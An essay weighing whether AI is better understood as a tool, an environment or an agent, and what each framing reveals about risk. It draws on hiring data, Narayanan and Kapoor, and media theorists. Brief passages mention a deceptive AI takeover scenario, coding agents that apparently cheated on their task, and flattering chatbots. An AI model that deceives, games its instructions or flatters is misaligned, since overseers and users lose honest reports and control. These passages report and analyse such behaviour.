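# AI as a Tool or as an Environment: What Each Framing Shows and Misses About Risk

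## Why it matters whether AI is called a tool or an environment

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often describe it as a tool, something that a person picks up for a task, uses well or badly, and puts down. Others describe it as an environment that surrounds people and changes them whether or not they use it. The choice of description affects which dangers people look for, and therefore what companies test and governments regulate. It also revives an older argument in the study of technology about how much people control the technologies they invent and how much they adapt to them.

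Online hiring is a case small enough to measure. On 19 April 2023 Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers bid for them, gave members on its more expensive plans a button that writes a cover letter to fit the job post. Employers could not see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) analysed 5.8 million bids for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from three months before the launch to five months after.

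The button worked as a tool, and anyone judging it as a product would probably have passed it. The researchers scored each letter by how much its distinctive keywords overlapped with those of the job post. Using the button raised that score by 1.31 standard deviations, a very large effect, and freelancers who had previously sent generic letters improved most. Access to the button may also have led to a few more callbacks (on this site, a private chat with the employer), though that estimate did not hold up under robustness checks.

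The marketplace as a whole also changed after the launch, in ways that inspecting a single letter would not have revealed. Before the launch, a letter closely tailored to the post suggested that the applicant had read it and taken some trouble, and employers called such applicants back more often. After the launch, that link weakened by 52% overall, by 70% for letters written with the button and by 36% for letters written without it. A freelancer who kept writing every letter by hand, as carefully as before, therefore got less for the effort. Employers relied more on reputation scores from past jobs, whose link with callbacks grew 22% stronger. This kind of shift favours established freelancers over newcomers.

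Some letters counted as unassisted in these figures may have come from an AI, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier and freelancers could paste job posts into ChatGPT. Cui and colleagues also found no change in total hiring or wages during the months they observed. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses data from the same site to simulate a market where written applications carry no information about ability. In that market, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation models an extreme case, and nobody has observed losses of that size.

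The same split appears in an office where almost everyone drafts with AI. A manager who thinks of AI as a tool will check whether the drafts are accurate, clear and quick to produce. A manager who thinks of it as an environment will worry about whether junior staff still learn to build an argument if they never write a first draft, whether a plain memo now looks careless beside the fluent ones, and what the firm should look for in recruits once any applicant can submit polished prose. A colleague who doesn't use AI may write drafts as good as ever, but the others now set the expected pace, and her appraisal may count AI use as well. Rediff's *AI Skills Enter Employee Performance Reviews* (2026) describes how the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks built AI use into its performance process. The newsletter AI Central reported in early 2026 that KPMG would grade AI use in its reviews and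 that Amazon had set an 80% weekly usage target for its internal coding tool. A technology's exit cost is what a person or organisation loses by not using it when others do. A spillover is an effect of one person's use on other people, users or not, such as the devaluing of handwritten cover letters.

### What a framing is

A framing is a choice of what to examine, where to draw its boundary, and which of its effects to include. In the hiring case, an analyst can focus on the button, include only its user and the letter within the boundary, and assess the letter's quality. Or the analyst can focus on the marketplace and assess what letters are still worth to the people who read and write them. Both descriptions are accurate, but they cannot reveal the same problems.

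Computer scientists and social scientists worked this out in some detail before chatbots arrived. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) used the term "framing trap" for the failure to model the whole system over which a standard such as fairness is supposed to hold. Their example is the software that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant, if released before trial, will fail to appear at a hearing. Within the narrowest frame, a developer checks only how well the predictions fit the recorded outcomes, and cannot even define fairness. A wider frame includes the data and facts about the people in it, such as race. The developer can then promise that, with certain cut-offs between low, medium and high risk, the racial disparity will stay below a stated size. But this frame still leaves out the judge, who receives the score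 only as a recommendation and decides whether the defendant goes home, pays bail or goes to jail. Some judges follow the score, some ignore it, and some may override it more often for one kind of defendant than for another. Even a mathematically correct promise about scores may therefore guarantee very little about who is jailed.

Wording alone can also influence how people think about an issue. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which people who thought of crime as a virus infecting their city were more likely to favour rehabilitation over punishment than people who thought of it as a beast. The paper's own study asked about 12,000 Americans, between May 2023 and August 2024, to complete the phrase "AI is like". Their answers fell into 20 main groups, including tool, brain, god and thief. These metaphors, together with how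 human, warm and competent they made AI sound, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it. The survey cannot show whether the metaphors shape these attitudes or result from them, since people may compare AI to a thief because they already distrust it.

### The tool, environment and agent framings

In the tool framing, AI is an instrument separate from its user, and its effects come from how it is designed and used. If something goes wrong, people look for a defect in the product or a mistake by the user. Garvey (2026), in *Generative AI is not just a tool for learning*, finds this language throughout university policies and course handbooks, which mostly present AI as a tool, a tutor or a helpful assistant.

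The environment framing describes AI as a surrounding condition that changes what people can do, want and notice, even if they do not use it. On this view, careful use offers only limited protection because much of the change comes from other people's use. In *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, the essayist Michael Sacasas (2026) distinguishes a tool from an environment by observing that one can put a tool down.

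The agent framing describes an AI system as something that pursues goals and acts on its own. This is partly a habit of speech, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, repeats a warning that phrases such as "AI thinks" can mislead even scientists. But the framing also increasingly describes products on sale accurately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines an AI agent as an AI system that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight.

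### What a risk assessment measures

The choice of framing matters in practice because it can influence what people decide to test. The usual test is a model evaluation, which examines what one AI model can do or tends to do, generally before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes capability evaluations as "almost ubiquitous", though uneven in rigour, and work on AI's wider effects on society as "greatly under-emphasized". Companies and regulators often tie their risk thresholds to evaluation results, so a risk usually can't hold up a release unless the evaluation covers it.

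This is partly a matter of convenience, because a developer can test the model before launch but cannot yet observe how society will react to it. No test of Freelancer.com's button in March 2023 could have recorded employers discounting cover letters, since employers had not yet received the letters. But the boundary also determines whose experience the assessment includes. The same research agenda cites an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. A study of users will miss all of them, though under the environment framing some of them are the right people to ask.

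*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) deliberately looked beyond the software. It used a language model to write 8,356 short scenarios of what might go wrong as AI agents enter 2,078 real job tasks. The prompt told the model to consider the software, how workers interact with it, and the effects on organisations and society. In the resulting collection, which also included a few hundred real cases, 21% of the scenarios concerned workers losing skills or the ability to oversee the work. AI incident databases often miss this kind of harm because they include only what somebody noticed and reported. However, the 21% is not a forecast, because a model generated nearly all the scenarios, and the 45 workers who rated a sample judged whether they were plausible, not how often they would occur. The share also depends on the prompt, which asked for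 harms beyond the software.

### Gradual and sudden loss of control

The boundary between tool and environment matters most for the largest risk that people attribute to AI, which is loss of human control. In the familiar version, an AI system, or several working together, becomes capable enough to outmanoeuvre the people and institutions that restrain it and suddenly seizes power, perhaps after a period of deception. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower version, in which AI takes over the work that now gives people their influence. Gradual disempowerment, or gradual loss of control, is the slow decline of human influence over the economy, state and culture without a coordinated AI takeover.

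A takeover fits the agent framing because it has a culprit and, at least in hindsight, a date. The obvious defence is to examine each system for dangerous abilities and hidden aims. But a gradual loss of human control might involve only systems that do what their owners ask, and every one of them could pass its evaluation. Kulveit and colleagues therefore hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent such a loss.

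The phrase "loss of control" is also ambiguous. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that most writers use it to mean losing control of the AI, while people care about control over their own lives, including food, shelter, friendships and decent work. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. The employers on Freelancer.com are a very mild example. They lost part of their ability to pick out keen applicants, though they found a partial substitute in reputation scores, and the letter-writing software gained no power over anybody. Kulveit and colleagues think a whole society could reach a point where the loss is effectively irreversible. That is a far stronger claim, and the hiring data provide no evidence for it.

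Official assessments have begun to include a slower loss of control, though it fits awkwardly into their categories. The Singapore agenda covers both passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it, and it names gradual disempowerment as one route. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places loss of control among malfunctions, next to unreliability, and puts labour-market effects and human autonomy under a separate heading of systemic risks. A slow loss of influence through jobs and habits of mind would fall under both headings, and it need not involve a malfunction.

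### Determinists, constructivists and media ecologists

Whether anyone could prevent such a slow loss depends on how technology and society affect each other, and scholars disagreed about that long before AI. Technological determinists hold that technology develops along a path people do not choose, or that it shapes society more than society shapes it. Social constructivists hold that social groups, with their interests and conflicts, decide what a technology becomes. Media ecologists, whose field began with Marshall McLuhan and Neil Postman, study media and technologies as environments that shape people's perception, thought and social life.

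Media ecology is close to the environment framing, but the other schools do not correspond to either framing. A determinist can believe that nobody could have stopped AI and still regard each product as an instrument that its buyer may use well or badly. A constructivist can accept that AI now surrounds everyone and still ask who shaped it and for whose benefit.

Authors also mix the positions. In an encyclical on AI that Sacasas discusses, Pope Leo XIV says technology is not neutral because it takes on the character of the people who devise, fund, regulate and use it. A constructivist could accept that, yet the Pope goes on to call AI "a valuable tool that requires vigilance". The writer Antón Barba-Kay, whom Sacasas quotes with approval, objects that this is what people mean when they call technology neutral, namely that it can serve good or ill and it is up to us to decide well. Margaryan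 rejects the agent framing in the title of *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool*, but then warns that people may grow dependent on the logic that AI tools encode and lose autonomy and privacy as a result, which is the kind of harm an environment does.

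## What it means to call AI a tool

Margaryan holds a common position, that AI is a tool but people may grow dependent on it and lose autonomy. Whether both claims can be true depends on what counts as a tool, and people who call AI a tool seldom say what would prove them wrong. Four conditions cover most of what they seem to mean, and anyone can check whether a particular product meets them.

A tool is separate from its user, whose skills and aims are the same after using it as before. It serves a purpose the user could have stated beforehand. The user can stop using it without losing much, even if everyone else continues. Its effects can be traced to particular uses and would not have happened without them. The letter-writing button on Freelancer.com served its users' purpose but did not meet this last condition, because employers would have discounted tailored letters just as heavily even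 if any one freelancer had not used it.

The computer scientists Gutierrez and Hernández (2026) set a stricter standard in *On the Meaning of the Web as an Object of Study*. They reserve the word "tool" for things that extend what a person can already do, under control that is "immediate and total", such as hammers and text editors. A machine takes over part of the work and shares control with its user. The paper's examples of machines are cars, washing machines and neural-network systems, so by this standard hardly any AI product is a tool. The paper is mainly about the Web and discusses AI mostly as a disruption to Web research. But its definitions show how loosely people use the word "tool" in ordinary speech, since they keep applying it to things that have long since begun to work without them.

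### A hammer, a compiler, a chatbot and a coding agent

| | Separate from the user | Serves the user's purpose | User can put it down | Effects trace to particular uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except the effects of making it |
| Compiler | Partly | Yes | Not without leaving the trade | Yes |
| Chatbot | Disputed | Usually | For a day, yes; in some jobs, no | A wrong answer does; a change in a market doesn't |
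| Coding agent | Disputed | If it follows the intent of the instructions | As for a chatbot | If someone keeps the records |

Elavsky (2025) points out in *Stop saying that AI is just a tool* that making even a hammer requires felled trees, mined ore, and laws to protect the workers who supply them, and that using the hammer well changes none of this. Likewise, good driving doesn't fix the damage that oil does to the climate, or the American cities that have become hard to walk in. The effects of making a hammer can at least be traced to a manufacturer, but nobody can trace the layout of a city to one person's driving, and people who live in such a city can't easily stop using a car.

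A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions that a processor can run. It works without supervision and has changed its users, few of whom could write those instructions themselves. A professional programmer who refused to use one would struggle to find work. Yet hardly anybody objects to calling it a tool. People seem willing to overlook lost skills and the difficulty of giving up a product when it works reliably and its mistakes are easy to find.

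Chatbots are less reliable than simpler tools, and it is harder to say whose purpose they serve. A chatbot that flatters people may please them without giving them the honest opinion they asked for. Choosing not to use one also takes more effort than it once did. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, compare AI with the internet of the 1990s, when the price of a computer and a slow connection delayed the decision to go online for years and people learned gradually. New AI features reach everyone at once, along with warnings about being left behind, so not using them is now "somewhat of an active choice".

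A coding agent is an AI agent that writes, runs and corrects software. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of several dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, found that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. In an earlier run the agents had appeared to cheat, and Google had added safeguards and started again. Google wrote that the final run needed no further human guidance, but it did not define what counted as guidance or say how many attempts the work took.

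Judging by that announcement, a coding agent can pass or fail the same conditions depending on how people set it up. Agents that cheat may follow an instruction literally but defeat its purpose. Tracing a fault to an engineer's decision or an agent's step requires the prompt, the code and the logs, and Google released none of them. Rabanser and colleagues still count the run as further evidence that agents can work more or less by themselves on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

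### Whether anybody can wield a language model

In October 2026 two programmers disagreed about whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are tools. Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, published "'AI' is Not a Tool" on 11 October, and Huahai (2026) replied the next day in *AI Is a Tool. Using It Well Takes Skill*. According to Huahai, Hickey argues that these models are automation because nobody can wield them. Using one lacks the intention, direction, feedback and expertise that go into handling a tool. Hickey also worries that readers who accept a summary in place of a paper miss much of what reading it would have taught them.

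Huahai grants the point about learning but denies that automation and tools exclude each other. Compilers and spreadsheets do much of their work automatically, but people still direct them by choosing the inputs, examining the results and deciding what to do next. A good tool is predictable and reliable, but a tool that lacks these qualities is still a tool. Huahai describes a programmer who asks a model to explain unfamiliar code, challenges the explanation, checks it against the source, tests a proposed change, rejects it and asks again. This takes expertise, and the programmer directs the work throughout. Huahai cares about whether people direct the tool skilfully or hand it work they neither understand nor check.

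Huahai is right about the narrow question of categories, because a definition that excludes language models for working unattended would also exclude compilers. But the reply also applies the word "tool" to a particular use of a product rather than to the product itself. The same coding agent is a tool for a programmer who reads its changes but not for a colleague who accepts them unread, and nobody could predict which it will be by inspecting the software. Google's run is hard to classify even on this account, because somebody evidently put a good deal of skill into the prompt so that as little skill as possible would be needed afterward.

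Hickey's word, "automation", helps raise questions of responsibility. The linguist Emily Bender, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2023) quotes on his blog, suggested using it in place of "AI" because people would then ask who is automating what, who benefits and who is accountable. So a person can deny that AI is a tool without excusing the people who deploy it. Describing AI as an agent is more likely to excuse them. Huahai objects to phrases such as "go rogue" and "conspire" because they suggest human motives without establishing any, and make what may be an engineering failure sound like the act of an independent being.

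### Neutral tools and tools that carry their makers' choices

Calling AI a tool is different from calling it neutral, though many people hear the two as the same claim. Calling a tool neutral means that any good or harm it does comes from the person using it. Elavsky believes that a tool carries its makers' choices, so its design favours some uses and users before anyone picks it up, but still calls AI a tool. Elavsky's example is a chair, whose design makes people sit still and face forward. Freelancer.com likewise made choices for its users when it offered its button only on the more expensive plans and decided what a good application should look like.

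The two claims lead to different remedies. Someone who thinks tools are neutral will want to teach or punish users, while someone who thinks tools reflect their makers' choices also has a reason to regulate manufacturers, and perhaps to ask who paid for the product.

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) belongs with the second group. He holds that technology is neither "a force antagonistic to humanity" nor "inherently evil", but is "never neutral", because its character comes from the people behind it. He therefore appeals to everyone involved to build for the common good and to "remain human".

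In his essay on the encyclical, "Should the Lion Lie Down With the Electric Lamb?", Antón Barba-Kay objects that this is still the neutral view. In the passage Michael Sacasas quotes, Barba-Kay adds that the word "tool" implies "a set of circumscribed and targeted uses", whereas AI has as many uses as language does. He compares AI to a drug because it changes the conditions under which people choose and think, and he likens calling it a valuable tool that requires vigilance to recommending cocaine with a pinch of salt.

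Part of this is unfair to the Pope. Holding investors and regulators responsible goes further than telling users to behave, and a government that accepted his doctrine would pass different laws. But Barba-Kay is right that both doctrines assume a person's judgement stays intact while using the product. If regular use weakens that judgement, vigilance is a poor safeguard because it depends on the same judgement. Better makers would help only if they could build a version without this effect.

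The encyclical's appeal to "remain human" partly answers the objection, because it suggests that the Pope thinks people could change for the worse. Barba-Kay would still ask whether AI changes people even when its makers have good intentions and its users are careful. A polluted river harms people who never chose it, but the pollution can be traced to the factories upstream and cleaned up. If the Pope has this kind of harm in mind, he is still treating AI's character as coming from the people behind it, and the objection stands. If he means that living with AI changes how people judge and desire, no matter who made it, he has accepted the objection and needs to explain who could still heed the call for vigilance.

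Barba-Kay's comparison of AI with drugs weakens the tool view less than he intends. Morphine affects patients' judgement, but doctors can still use it because someone who has not taken it sets the dose. People could treat AI the same way if there were enough teachers, managers and officials whose own judgement did not depend on it. Whether there are enough is a question of evidence, which neither the Pope's wording nor Barba-Kay's can settle.

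### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, is the most developed account of AI risk within the tool framing. It describes AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". It also classes electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. The essay rejects technological determinism, particularly the idea that AI is an agent that decides its own future.

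A new method such as the large language model does little until someone builds a product with it, people learn to use the product, and firms and laws change around it. Each of these steps can only happen so fast. Electric power was available for nearly forty years before it showed up in the productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they organised and trained their workers. Safety rules slow adoption further in dangerous work such as medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades, even if the technology improves quickly.

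That leaves time to build controls. Writers who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, tend to assume that it will gain great power, so they focus on giving it aims that suit people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to prevent capable systems from gaining that much power in the first place. Most of their methods come from ordinary engineering and computer security. These methods include audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set threshold, access limited to what the task needs, and designs that let people reverse an action. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it.

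The paper gives only a small role to the rule that a human must approve every decision. It argues that in most settings, either the human approves decisions without really checking them, or a less safe competitor wins. This is in slight tension with its confidence that market forces will mostly keep people in charge, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. It cites self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, was ahead in 2025, while Cruise had lost its licence and was about to shut down, and Uber had been forced to sell its self-driving unit.

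Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as the counterexample. Companies competed to make their feeds more dependent on recommendation algorithms, and neither customers nor regulators stopped them. When a car crashes, investigators can usually connect the harm to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Harm from social media is hard to connect to the product, and researchers still dispute the link. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Their optimism about control is therefore strongest where effects can be traced to particular uses, and AI most resembles a tool in those cases. Their essay does not cover military AI.

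#### Misuse, misalignment and systemic risk

The essay sorts risks into accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. It argues that the main defences against misuse have to lie outside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the customer is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so spam filters and browser warnings will do more good than training the model to refuse. The essay classes catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system does great damage by acting against its developer's or user's intent, as speculative, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. Astronomers were similarly unsure in early 2025 whether the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth. More research could settle the question of misalignment. The essay also expects organisations to test systems in less important work before trusting them with more.

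Narayanan and Kapoor, who defend the tool view, argue that if AI is normal technology, systemic risks become "far more important" than catastrophic ones. Systemic risks include job losses, inequality, concentrated power, the decline of the free press and the erosion of trust. They compare these risks to the harsh working conditions and exploitation that came with the Industrial Revolution. In their account, the harm comes from people and organisations that use AI to advance their own interests, while AI amplifies existing instabilities. They think such risks are extremely serious but unlikely to threaten human survival.

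The events on Freelancer.com fit this account fairly well. Each freelancer pursued an ordinary interest, and together they made tailored letters worth less. But the audits and monitoring in the essay would not have caught this, since nothing was wrong with the button or any single letter.

#### Resilience as a policy

For risks that escape control, the essay recommends resilience, by which it means making harm from shocks both less likely and less severe. Some of its proposals would help whatever AI turns out to be, such as protecting the free press, early-warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. Releasing models openly and encouraging competition would spread power more widely, but the essay admits that these measures could also make a superintelligent system harder to control. It rejects nonproliferation, which would restrict powerful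 AI to a few developers, because the knowledge is already widespread and a single leak or failure could defeat the policy.

Critics have challenged the inference that AI is a normal technology because its effects arrive slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier inventions. An online post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, asks how anyone can call systems normal if they reason almost as generally as people do. In their guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so people can intervene at many points, however fast the models improve.

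In the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they should have made it clearer that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as for catastrophes. They cite AI companions and the mental-health crises that flattering chatbots have contributed to as effects that surprised most observers. They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly. But they doubt that even this would produce superintelligence, because many of the limits on AI lie outside the software, such as the time it takes to test a drug or reform an institution.

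By 2026 the dispute had moved to security. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asks whether AI is normal. He accepts the argument about jobs but thinks the dangers from cyberattacks and biological weapons justify extraordinary action by governments, such as preventing companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, reply that their case on misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. It never rested on slow diffusion, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. They also argue that AI has no bottleneck like the enriched uranium that regulators of nuclear weapons could control, and that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones.

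The 2026 essay is less optimistic than the original. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that automated detection of software flaws usually favours defenders. A year later they acknowledged that AI might upset that balance, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They also concede that the American government has done little to build resilience, which requires many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, and they suspect that restricting a few companies is tempting because it is much easier. This is a serious difficulty for their policy, because they have shown that resilience would be less burdensome if governments pursued it but have also explained why governments might not.

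### What the tool framing does well

A case from the 2025 essay shows why the tool framing has lasted. The American software company Epic sold hospitals a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed highly accurate in Epic's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One reason was that its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had been relying on doctors to suspect an infection first.

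Someone who regards the program as a tool knows what to do next. Epic is responsible for the design, and the hospital for relying on it. One can test the program by comparing its warnings with what happened to patients on real wards, then either remove the faulty input and test again or stop using the program. A hospital could start on this the same week, without a theory of how AI is changing medicine.

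The framing also discourages people from passing responsibility to the software. The writer Seth Godin, whom FlowingData quotes, compares AI to a hammer, since the person holding it decides which nails need hammering and answers for the result. The comparison leaves out the manufacturer, but people who think that tools carry their makers' choices can include the manufacturer too. They can also ask for better tests. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a later paper, with Kapoor and Narayanan among its authors, that proposes measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. If an agent succeeds nine times in ten, a buyer still needs to know whether it fails on the same tasks every time or at random, since only consistent failures are easy to plan around.

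Lawmakers can use the tool framing in the same way. A review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that the case for treating AI as normal technology is not an argument against laws on existing harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation. Such laws can name an offence and an offender. Car regulators took this approach when they revoked Cruise's licence. They did not need to decide whether self-driving cars would change how people live in cities.

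## What it means to call AI an environment

Cars changed city life even for people who don't drive. In *The Whale and the Reactor*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1986) recalls a young man who liked to take long walks at night in San Diego, where the police repeatedly arrested him as a suspicious character. The US Supreme Court decided in his favour, since he had done nothing illegal. Where people expect everyone to drive, a man on foot late at night can look odd enough to arrest, even if no car is faulty and no driver has made a mistake.

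Winner thinks that knowing how engineers build cars, how people drive them and what traffic law requires does little to explain such an arrest. He blames the habit of sorting every question about technology into making and using. Making is for engineers, and using seems too simple to need thought, since one picks up a telephone, talks and puts it down. Neither category covers how telephones and cars change what people expect of each other, so hardly anyone discusses these changes until they have happened. Winner calls this inattention technological somnambulism, or sleepwalking, and compares it to signing a series of contracts and finding out the terms afterwards.

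Winner noticed one such change as it began. A student told him that a term paper would be late because it had "crashed" that morning. Winner assumed the argument had collapsed, but the student meant that the shared computer holding the paper had stopped working. The student was asking him to accept a new kind of excuse. Winner soon got used to computers crashing, and crashes affected his own papers too.

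Winner calls activities that people have absorbed in this way "forms of life", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who used it for the shared activities that language is part of. In the 1980s anyone could switch off a television set, but nobody could remove television from the life around them, because Americans watched for about seven hours a day and talked about the programmes at work. Winner thinks that few activities are wholly new, however. He counts air travel among them, but cartoons are a new way to keep children occupied, which parents have always had to do.

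### McLuhan on why people don't notice

Marshall McLuhan had used the word "somnambulism" for much the same attitude two decades earlier. In *Understanding Media* (1964), he quotes General David Sarnoff as saying that the products of modern science are neither good nor bad in themselves, and that their value depends on how people use them. McLuhan replies that one could say the same of the smallpox virus. He thinks Sarnoff overlooks the effects a medium has regardless of its content. His plainest example is the electric light, which has no content. Whether it lights an operation or a baseball game, it changes when and where people can do things together. Railways also created new kinds of cities and work, whatever freight they carried. McLuhan's phrase "the medium is the message" means that what matters about a technology is the change of "scale or pace or pattern" it introduces.

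McLuhan offered more than one explanation of why people miss a new technology's effects. In Playboy's *Marshall McLuhan Interview* (1969), he said that every medium extends a human sense or organ, and that the nervous system protects itself by numbing that area, leaving people as unaware of the technology's effects as a fish is of water. He gave no evidence for this physiology. In *The Relation of Environment to Anti-Environment* (1966), he borrowed a simpler idea from Bertrand Russell. If bath water warmed by only half a degree an hour, the bather wouldn't know when to scream. Slow change shifts the standard by which people would judge it, which can happen without any numbing. In an office where almost everyone drafts with AI, a manager who finds a plain memo careless may have forgotten that she used to think such memos were fine.

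People can notice an environment by contrasting it with something else. As McLuhan wrote in *Culture is our Business* (1970), "Without an anti-environment, all environments are invisible." He gave the role of creating anti-environments mainly to artists, though in *The Medium is the Massage* (1967) he extended it to all the arts and sciences. He thought schools trained people to judge the printed word, but nothing trained them to judge electric media. A team that worked without AI for a month would create a modest anti-environment, since it would find out which tasks had become harder.

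Researchers can also study a new environment by comparing it with the old one. In *The Invisible Environment* (1967), McLuhan argued that people cannot know what a new environment is until they see how it affects the old one. Cui and colleagues could tell that tailored cover letters had lost value on Freelancer.com because they could compare them with letters from before the button existed.

### Williams on what McLuhan leaves out

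McLuhan said little about who owns a medium. The critic Raymond Williams objected in *Television* (1975) that if the medium is the cause, everything people ordinarily call history becomes one of its effects. If television affects people the same way whoever controls it and whatever they broadcast, there is no point in arguing about ownership or programmes. Williams wasn't surprised that the people who ran broadcasting liked the theory. He also ridiculed McLuhan's "global village", because instant worldwide transmission was only a technical possibility, and existing authorities selected and controlled almost everything transmitted.

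The interview supports his claim. McLuhan suggested that computers could adjust the media to steady a country's emotions. Italy might get five fewer hours of television during an election to encourage newspaper reading, and Venezuela might get 25 extra hours to calm people whom radio had excited. He didn't explain who would give the instructions. When the interviewer asked how this differed from brainwashing, McLuhan conceded that the alarm might be justified but called it "useless and distracting".

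*The Technology and the Society*, the opening chapter of Williams's book, first published in 1974, lists nine things people may mean when they say that television has altered the world. In five of them, an invention appears and society changes as a result. In the other four, television is a symptom of a society that would have entertained or manipulated people anyway by other means. Williams thought both groups wrongly treated invention as happening by itself, outside society, and he did not conclude that television was a neutral tool. People foresaw television and looked for ways to build it long before they had the crucial parts, and progress was slow while few investors saw a use for it.

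He himself argues that power, money and inherited circumstances limit and steer what people do with a technology but do not fix the outcome. For example, early in the industrial revolution, Britain's ruling class decided to teach working people to read but not to write. Reading would let them follow instructions and study the Bible, while writing seemed unnecessary for people who would have no orders to give. But learning to read also enabled them to read the radical press.

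If Williams is right, anyone who calls AI an environment should also identify who made it and who could change it. Freelancer.com could have labelled AI-assisted letters, which might have protected the freelancers who wrote their own. An account in which AI devalues letters by its nature would omit that choice. Still, Williams valued McLuhan's attention to the differences between speech, print and television. *The Technology is not the Cultural Form*, an article on the two men, describes Williams as trying to recover the early promise of McLuhan's work.

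#### Forecasts that failed

McLuhan's predictions have also fared badly. In 1969 he said that elections would become meaningless, that New York, Chicago and Los Angeles would disappear, that antigravity machines would replace cars and that the stock market would soon be dead. In the same interview, he promised to discard any statement that events did not support. These failures are strong evidence against the idea that one can predict a society's future from its media, but much weaker evidence against his claim that people are slow to notice what a medium has changed.

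Media ecologists can defend themselves by saying that they describe tendencies, which people may resist. McLuhan's position was unclear. He told Playboy that the future use of computers to shape whole societies was "in our own hands", but in his next answer he said that he couldn't stop such trends even if he thought them disastrous. Robert Logan (2019), in *McLuhan Misunderstood*, calls him probably the most misunderstood scholar of his time, but some of the blame must be McLuhan's. Winner is clearer. He rejects determinism as much too strong because people face real choices while a technology is developing. He complains that people seldom notice these choices, though they could start to.

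### Postman, Ellul and Illich

Neil Postman put the case simply in his 1998 Denver talk, *Five Things We Need to Know About Technological Change*, where he called technological change "ecological". He compared it to a drop of red dye that spreads through a beaker of clear water and colours all of it. In the same way, he argued, the printing press produced a different Europe. He thought such changes were largely irreversible.

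The dye comparison is too neat, since dye spreads evenly and the effects of technology don't. Postman himself said earlier in the talk that every new technology benefits some people, harms others and leaves a few unaffected. His example was the printing press, which Protestants cheered and which left Catholics distraught. As a Jew at the time, he said, he would hardly have cared whether Martin Luther or the Pope inspired the next pogrom. He wanted people to ask who gains from a technology and whose interests its promoters represent. He blamed the entrepreneurs who ran American television for turning politics into entertainment, though they only meant to make money. Williams's objection to McLuhan therefore applies much less to Postman.

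Postman also described a blindness different from the fish's ignorance of water, in which people can see a technology perfectly well but forget that somebody made it. When he asked his students when the alphabet was invented, they were as astonished as if he had asked when clouds were invented. He expected most Americans to find it ridiculous to limit television broadcasts to the hours between 5 and 11 p.m., because it would seem to them like changing nature.

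In his 1992 book *Technopoly*, Postman divided cultures into three kinds. A tool-using culture builds water mills to solve physical problems and cathedrals to serve its religion, and its beliefs limit what people do with their tools. In a technocracy, tools challenge those beliefs, as the telescope challenged the idea that the earth is the centre of the universe, but religion and custom keep much of their influence. In a technopoly, people look to technology for authority and purpose, and other ways of thinking lose their standing. He thought the United States had become a technopoly, and cited doctors who rely on excessive testing instead of their own judgement.

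On this scheme, the same AI program could be a tool in a hospital where doctors readily overrule it and something more than a tool in a hospital where its output is treated as final. But whole countries rarely fit one category, since a family may trust a scan completely and also pray before the operation.

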